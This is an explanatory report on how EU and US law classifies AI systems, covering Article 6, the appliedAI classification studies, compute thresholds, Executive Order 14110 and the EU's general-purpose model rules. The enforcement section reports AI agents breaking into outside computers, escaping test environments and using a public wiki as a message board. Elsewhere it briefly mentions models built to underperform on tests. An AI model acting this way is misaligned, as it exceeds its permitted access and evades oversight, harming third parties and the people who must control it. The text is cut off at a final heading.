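The program's purpose is now one on the list, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The employer therefore takes on the duties of a developer, perhaps without its legal department knowing. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because shortlisting people from their CVs involves profiling.

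The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the original developer must, in this situation, give the employer technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and provide access for testing. The developer has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a small employer with a provider's duties and no right under this provision to the information it needs. The employer would then have to rely on a separate rule that requires a written agreement with suppliers of models and tools for high-risk systems.

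### How reliably people classify real systems

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested the draft categories on 106 systems. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, took the systems from a public library of examples in ten company functions, including marketing, purchasing and human resources. Using a method it had developed with partner companies, it checked whether each product was an AI system, whether the law applied to it, and whether the law prohibited it or classed it as high-risk.

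| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. The Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Results varied widely between functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk, and seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

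Many of the doubts came from ordinary words. The draft listed systems that allocate "tasks" to workers, and appliedAI could not tell whether a suggested route for a lorry driver was a task. It proposed that the answer depend on whether the driver suffers for ignoring the suggestion. It also asked whether a bank legally required to look for money laundering acts "on behalf of" the police. Both terms have the open texture that Hart described.

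The study cannot show what share of all AI in Europe is high-risk. appliedAI left out medicine, education and public administration, where many of the listed uses occur, and some of the systems it included may not be in use in Europe. Some cases were unclear only because the published descriptions were too short. The rules were also still in draft and lacked the exemption found in the final version. A count of systems also doesn't measure how many people each one affects, and a single program that decides on welfare benefits could matter more than all 14 marketing tools.

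In a larger study in 2026, the appliedAI Institute, a non-profit subsidiary of the initiative, classified the products of 628 German AI startups under the final Act. A language model searched the web for each company's products and found 2,451 uses. Five language models then voted on the tier of each use, and two people checked the results. The study could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559 startups, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

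The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, while the appliedAI Institute counted a German AI startup as high-risk if any one of its products was. The average startup had about four uses. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. A firm's products tend to resemble one another, so the share per application is probably above 7%. The Institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups, but its startup figure does not show that the share per application is above 15%. The Institute also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which could only have lowered its count.

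The language models put 197 of the 559 startups (35%) in the high-risk tier, and the human reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower one. The models' labels matched the final labels for 89.6% of startups. This probably overstates how often independent experts would agree with the models, because the reviewers saw the models' labels first. The reviewers never moved a startup up into the high-risk tier, which could mean that the models missed no high-risk startups or that the reviewers checked lower-risk labels less carefully.

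In practice, engineers and product managers often have to classify systems under the Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one global company a web tool that led them through the Act's questions. Eleven worked through a real project while researchers watched, and half of those who answered a later questionnaire said they had felt confident. Of the other 67, who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about Annex I and outside assessment, which can require detailed knowledge of some 20 product laws.

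Some participants mistakenly considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use. Others struggled because their system had many functions or was still in development. Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, but not whether the answers were right. The company has more than 100,000 employees, so its staff may know more about product law than those at a small firm.

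Language models are fairly good at sorting AI systems into the Act's risk tiers when the systems are clearly described. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model classified artificial scenarios by tier. It found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and it was right 82% of the time when it labelled a scenario high-risk. It had more trouble separating the two lowest tiers, where different keywords could change its answer. Real products are described more vaguely, so a company would probably get worse results with its own systems.

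*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a test from November 2026. The correct answer to one question was that a system is clearly not high-risk. An assistant that used GPT-5.5 replied that the system would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. The judge marked this almost circular reply as too ambiguous, though a cautious lawyer might have written the same thing.

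All these studies lack authoritative classifications to check against, so they compare one reading of the Act with another or ask people how they felt about their own reading. Until courts begin to decide cases, nobody can say how often companies classify their systems correctly.

### Guidelines and postponement

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on Article 6 with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline and published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month from its original closing date of 23 June and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

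The guidelines will not be legally binding. In *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the part covering both routes, the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need a written argument. The law firm Gowling WLG advises most businesses to start planning around the draft now.

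The draft covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a job such as screening applicants among agents that work together. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component stays outside the tier only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

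The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for the product route. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The National Law Review warns companies that the delay is not a general pause. Most of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

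Case A is classified as high-risk, but the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to it yet, so an applicant whom it wrongly rejects in December 2026 can turn to discrimination or data protection law but not to those rules. Some systems may never have to comply. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, the provider can go on selling the same type until it significantly changes the design, as the law firm Cuatrecasas also stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The providers of two identical hiring tools could therefore have different duties because one tool went on sale a week earlier. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

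### Can "high-risk" define advanced AI?

The high-risk tier fails as a definition of advanced AI. It covers Case A, which a student could build on a laptop, but not Case D, the best general model of its day, as long as the developer sells it as an all-purpose assistant and nobody adapts it for a listed use. The same is true of Case B, the smaller firm's chat model, because classification under Article 6 does not depend on training compute or the developer's size.

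The high-risk rules are even harder to apply to Case C, the protein-design model. None of the eight areas includes biological design, and a criminal's use of the model to make a toxin would not be its intended purpose. The Act also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. The model might be high-risk if it became part of a medical device, but for reasons unrelated to toxins.

Newer kinds of AI are also classified by their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent's high-risk status depends on its area of application and not on its architecture. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a new list of technical codes, but the codes only help to show which independent bodies are competent to assess which systems. The appliedAI Institute found that 12.6% of the German startups working with generative AI were high-risk, about half the share among all the startups.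 One would expect a higher share than average if the category tracked how advanced the technology is.

The Commission chose to classify AI systems by their use because it wanted to protect people from harm, and harm to a particular person usually depends on what someone does with a system. A program that summarises documents can be harmless in a marketing department but ruin someone's career when a human resources department uses it. A law that covered only the most powerful models would not protect people who are rejected for a job, refused a loan or given the wrong mark because of a simpler system, even though such a system can wrong thousands of people.

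The list also gives companies a kind of certainty that a definition by effect cannot. A firm planning a hiring tool can read Annex III before it writes any code, and faster chips do not make the list obsolete. Schuett's scoring also supports listing uses if the law aims to make particular uses safer, because only definitions by application avoided over-inclusion.

Classifying AI by its purpose is most certain for products with one job. In the appliedAI studies, the classification of 40% of systems was unclear in 2023 and 11% of startups were unclassified in 2026, although the studies used different methods and versions of the law. The appliedAI Institute doubts that every system has a single intended purpose, and Schnitzer and colleagues saw users struggle most with systems that had many functions. The most capable models have more functions than anything else on the market, so a test based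 on purpose is least certain for the systems that a law on advanced AI would be about.

It also gives the provider considerable influence over the result. A developer can describe its model as a general assistant and forbid high-risk uses in its terms, and responsibility then passes to whoever ignores the terms. This is reasonable if the danger arises from the new use, but much less so if it lies in something the model can do for any user, such as helping to break into computer networks, because customers cannot remove that ability.

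A legislature worried about such abilities needs a second test that applies to the model itself. The EU reached this view while it was still negotiating the AI Act, and South Korea has since combined a similar "high-impact" category with a separate rule for large models. According to the European Parliament's research service, the AI Act now regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

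## 2023: general-purpose models and the first compute thresholds

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the AI Act was still a draft that classified products by their intended purpose, and ChatGPT was meant to help with almost anything. If a school, a bank and a hospital each built a product on its underlying model, all three products would inherit any flaw in that model. But the draft put most duties on the companies that sold finished products, and they could not see how OpenAI had trained the model.

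The member states had started work on this problem before ChatGPT appeared. The position they adopted a week after its release still classified systems by use. A general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose had to meet adapted high-risk requirements, unless its provider ruled out all such uses in the instructions. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every provider of a "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy replied in November that the law should regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct.

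The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that kept the risk tiers and added separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The negotiators therefore needed a legal test for "most capable", and two candidates already existed.

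### Two meanings of "frontier AI"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping to design biological weapons and evading human control. The British government defined them differently for the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the summit's declaration, which also mentioned narrow AI with comparably harmful capabilities.

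The definition by danger is absolute. It covers every model that can do serious harm, whether there are none or fifty. The Bletchley wording is relative, so it always covers the most capable models, even if they are harmless. A relative definition is easier to apply, because officials can compare test scores without deciding how much help with a weapon is too much. It also keeps the number of regulated companies small. But it stops covering a model that competitors have overtaken, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

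Neither wording gives a developer a clear answer before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this. One simple option they suggested was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

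training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024 with roughly 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year with roughly 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, needed about 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) = 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Only the larger model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and neither reaches 10^26.

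The formula suits common types of language model but not every design. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 3×10^14 operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

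Developers can choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 9×10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17×10^25, which is over the EU's threshold, and still have met this requirement. If an estimate is between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data with another model, even if they discarded most of that data. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where developers train a small model to imitate a large "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either. The small model can therefore fall below the threshold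 even though its abilities come partly from a parent far above it.

### Why compute looked like a proxy for ability

Lawmakers had reason to think that these totals would indicate something about what a model could do. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured the *loss* of each, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the model had much less effect. When developers used compute efficiently, loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced loss by about 11%.

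Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula above, training took 5.9×10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0×10^23 for Gopher. A legal threshold based on compute would therefore have treated the two models as nearly equal, while one based on parameters would have ranked Gopher, the weaker model, far higher.

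The curves were also regular enough to support forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Models with lower loss had generally done better on examinations and programming tests, although developers could not tell from the loss which particular skills a model would gain.

The main practical appeal of compute thresholds for regulators was that developers know their compute budget before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without a separate rule. People disagreed from the start about whether compute tracks capability closely enough, and the disagreement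 sharpened in 2024 and 2025.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States was the first country to impose duties based on compute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". Its definition, worded much like Anderljung and colleagues', covered broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security.

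No company could have known for certain whether its next model fitted that description, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied interim numbers until then:

- more than 10^26 operations for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

Computing clusters also had a threshold, based on how fast they could run. Companies whose models exceeded the model thresholds had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release the models.

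No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models that design proteins or genes are much smaller than chat models and may still help someone make a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that the US company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. A single threshold for all models would have either excluded ESM3 or covered many ordinary chatbots.

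The Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, the Biden administration could act quickly, and its successor could end the scheme just as easily. California later put the 10^26 threshold into a statute.

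### The EU's definitions

The EU wrote its compute threshold into legislation, alongside much vaguer language. The AI Act relies mainly on three definitions in Article 3, all of which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines.

Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition covers such models however the provider distributes them, but excludes those that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

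Article 3(64) defines *high-impact capabilities* as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The wording is almost identical to that of the relative test from Bletchley.

Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk* as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

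Because the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, the class of models it covers changes over time. The European Commission states that the required level is not fixed and that it expects the level to rise as models improve. Providers cannot look up the current level anywhere. On its own, this definition would fail Schuett's test of precision about as badly as "transformative AI" does.

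### A sharp trigger for a vague standard

Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a tenth of the American threshold. At the time of the political agreement, the Commission said this threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini.

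A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep counting, because any later training it does counts toward the same model's total. For example, a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP will cross the threshold if its provider uses another 2×10^24 FLOP to improve its reasoning.

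In its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The obvious evidence is benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. The European Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as grounds for exemption, because it believes a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that must be managed.

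The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. This process is much stricter than the exemption for high-risk systems, which a provider can claim without convincing a regulator.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria it must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users have access. In its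 guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and only for new reasons.

| Question | Test | Form | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a general-purpose model? | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks | Vague standard | Provider |
| Must the provider notify? | More than 10^25 FLOP | Sharp rule | Provider |
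| Can a model above the line escape? | No systemic risk, because of its specific characteristics | Vague standard | Commission |
| Can a model below the line come in? | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | Vague standard | Commission |

The compute threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission must first raise the question of a model's systemic risk, and which of them must prove its case. A firm that trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP knows that it need not notify anyone. But it cannot be sure that it has no systemic-risk duties, because Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. If an unusually efficient model matched the capabilities of the leading models, its provider would in principle owe the full duties from that moment, even though it had crossed no threshold it could have measured.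 Fining the provider would raise a problem of fair notice. The Commission could avoid this by designating the model first, since duties under a designation begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

The mixed form also limits the costs Kaplow describes, because most developers only have to do a multiplication, while officials spend their time on the few models near or above the threshold.

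Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This is quicker than passing a new law or most of the American rulemaking that Van Arsdale and Frazier describe. The Commission has said that it could adjust the figure or introduce further thresholds. The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

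Pressure to use this power came partly from the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, because the definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been right when the Act passed and it applied to a handful of models, but doubted that it would stay right for long. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, whereas a definition based on the most advanced models should cover about as many as before.

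### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act contains no number for the lower tier, so a small developer could not easily tell whether its model was general-purpose at all. The European Commission tried to solve this on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. It considered listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform and decided that this was not feasible. Instead, its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

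- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, are general enough to count as general-purpose. The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to be the compute typically used to train such a model. The European Commission checked it against eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. Only the model with the most parameters fell below the threshold. The smallest exceeded it because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

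An earlier draft had put the figure at 10^22. The European Commission raised it tenfold after concluding that the draft's reference models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the developers that the Act should cover.

The European Commission emphasizes language because, in its view, models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings so wide a range of skills. Image and video models are narrower, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many different things.

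The two conditions are only an indication. A model that meets both but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that misses one can still qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines give examples of narrow models that are excluded, each trained with 10^24 FLOP: programs that transcribe speech, read text aloud, play chess, forecast the weather or compose songs. The Commission also says that a program that sharpens images meets the indicator because it generates images, although the indicator refers to images made from text. That program is excluded either way because it is narrow.

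Like the upper tier, the lower tier uses a compute threshold as the default, backed by a judgement about the model's ability. The lower threshold has less legal force because it comes from guidelines, which are not binding (nor are those on high-risk systems), while the 10^25 presumption is part of the Act. The European Commission (2025) also published six reports by outside experts whose work had informed the guidelines, including one on compute thresholds and one on categorising general-purpose models.

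### Modified models

Companies often adapt one another's models, usually by training them further on their own data. If every adaptation produced a new regulated model, thousands of small firms would become providers. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

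For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which very few companies could afford. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A firm that adapts a very large model can therefore face a threshold about a quarter as high just because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

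The threshold is relative so that small and large models are treated equally, since training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a large model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission like any other provider. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion and called it mainly forward-looking.

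Using a third of the original compute is a plausible sign that a modification has made a model much more capable, but a poor sign that it has made the model less safe, because training a model to ignore its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute that built it. The general test covers systemic risk as well as capabilities, so it could still apply to such a change even though the compute used would fall far below the one-third indicator.

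### The four cases

The American and European thresholds produce different results for three of the four invented cases.

| Case | Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | EU model rules |
|---|---|---|
| A: small model that ranks job applicants | Not covered | Not a general-purpose model |
| B: small firm's chat model, 4×10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| C: protein-design model, 10^24 FLOP | Covered by the biological line | Not a general-purpose model |
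| D: best general model of its day, 8×10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk |

Case A remains a high-risk system under the EU's other track, which is the point of keeping both.

Case B shows that the EU test does not depend on a developer's size. A firm with $50 million in revenue has the same kinds of duties as a much larger one. As under the high-risk rules, a fine can reach €15 million, about a third of this firm's yearly revenue. If the leading models have moved well ahead, the firm may be able to rebut the presumption by submitting benchmark scores and arguing that its model no longer matches them. The Commission would judge whether training compute at four times the threshold weighs heavily against the firm.

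The EU rules fail to cover Case C, and changing the compute threshold would not fix this. The model has ten times the compute in the 10^23 indicator, but it produces protein sequences rather than language and has one narrow skill, much like the weather model in the guidelines. The Commission cannot designate it either, because designation applies only to general-purpose models. The revoked American order covered it because its drafters considered one kind of training data dangerous in itself. The non-binding Bletchley declaration was also broad enough to include it.

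The developer in Case D would have little chance of rebutting the EU presumption, because the test is whether a model matches the most advanced models, and its model is the most advanced.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

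The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office must therefore have some idea of which providers belong in that class, but it has not made this public. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

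By early December 2026, the European Commission had announced no designation under Annex XIII and no successful rebuttal of the presumption. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It appears not to have published one. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has rebutted the presumption in private, or whether the threshold has simply worked, with every leading developer notifying the Commission and none seeing any prospect of an exemption.

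Events have instead tested a part of the definition that got little attention in 2023. In the summer and autumn of 2026, it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission over one case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so OpenAI seems to accept that it is one. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

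Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The doubt arises because Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses only for research or testing before release. An agent that escapes during a test may be running on such a model, even if the model's training used ten times the compute threshold.

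The European Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, so the Act would probably cover a new version of a model already on sale. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The hardest case is a wholly new model that nobody outside the company has used. Under the Act, its provider should notify the Commission during training, but the model may not legally count as a general-purpose model until release.

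The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. The questions covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, the changes the companies had made, and reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A decision in those proceedings could be the first official ruling on where the research exception ends.

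Regulators still largely have to trust the compute figures that providers report. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Outsiders could estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, but leading developers often publish neither. The AI Office can demand both numbers and fine a company for a false answer, but it would still need a way to detect false answers.

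## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over compute as a proxy

Soon after compute thresholds entered the law, researchers began to argue about whether training compute was a good enough sign of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended it as the best starting point available. Heim and Koessler both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) restated her argument for policymakers. Cohere had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but readers can check most of the evidence themselves.

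### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy". They argue that regulators still need a cheap way to find the few models worth examining, and that compute has practical advantages no other measure combines:

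- Developers can calculate it with little effort.
- Developers can estimate it before training, so a duty to guard a model against theft can begin before there is anything to steal.
- Evasion is costly, because a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model.
- Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or training data.
- It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price for chips.

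Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring risk, but nobody can run them before training starts. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer can choose favorable tests or build a model to underperform when tested. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to select models for testing, then use the results to decide which safeguards those models need. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full risk assessment.

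Part of Hooker's essay argues against the stronger claim that compute alone can rank models by risk. She points out that two models trained with the same compute fall into the same tier even if only one has had safety training. This is a minor problem if the threshold only selects which models to examine, since regulators would examine both and could discover the difference. Her objection about dangerous models below the threshold is more serious, because nobody routinely examines those. The dispute therefore depends largely on how capable a model can become while staying below the threshold.

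Hooker also objects that no government has justified its threshold. Scaling laws predict loss, and she notes that many rest on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute, but others erratically. Nobody can therefore say that a particular danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler agree that the uncertainty is large, but see it as a reason to examine the biggest models closely. Their argument reasonably supports a duty to notify and test, but it would only weakly support a ban.

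### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's main evidence is that small models kept overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, training Llama 3 8B took about 7×10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 4×10^24. Both totals are well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the example does not show a model below the threshold beating one above it.

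*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This became less true in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, scores 2.09. The much smaller o3-mini, released a month earlier, scores 2.29 at its highest reasoning setting. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where o3-mini was strongest, so the scale may overstate its lead. Even so, a rule based only on training compute would have directed regulators to GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two models on these tests.

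### Five sources of ability and what the laws count

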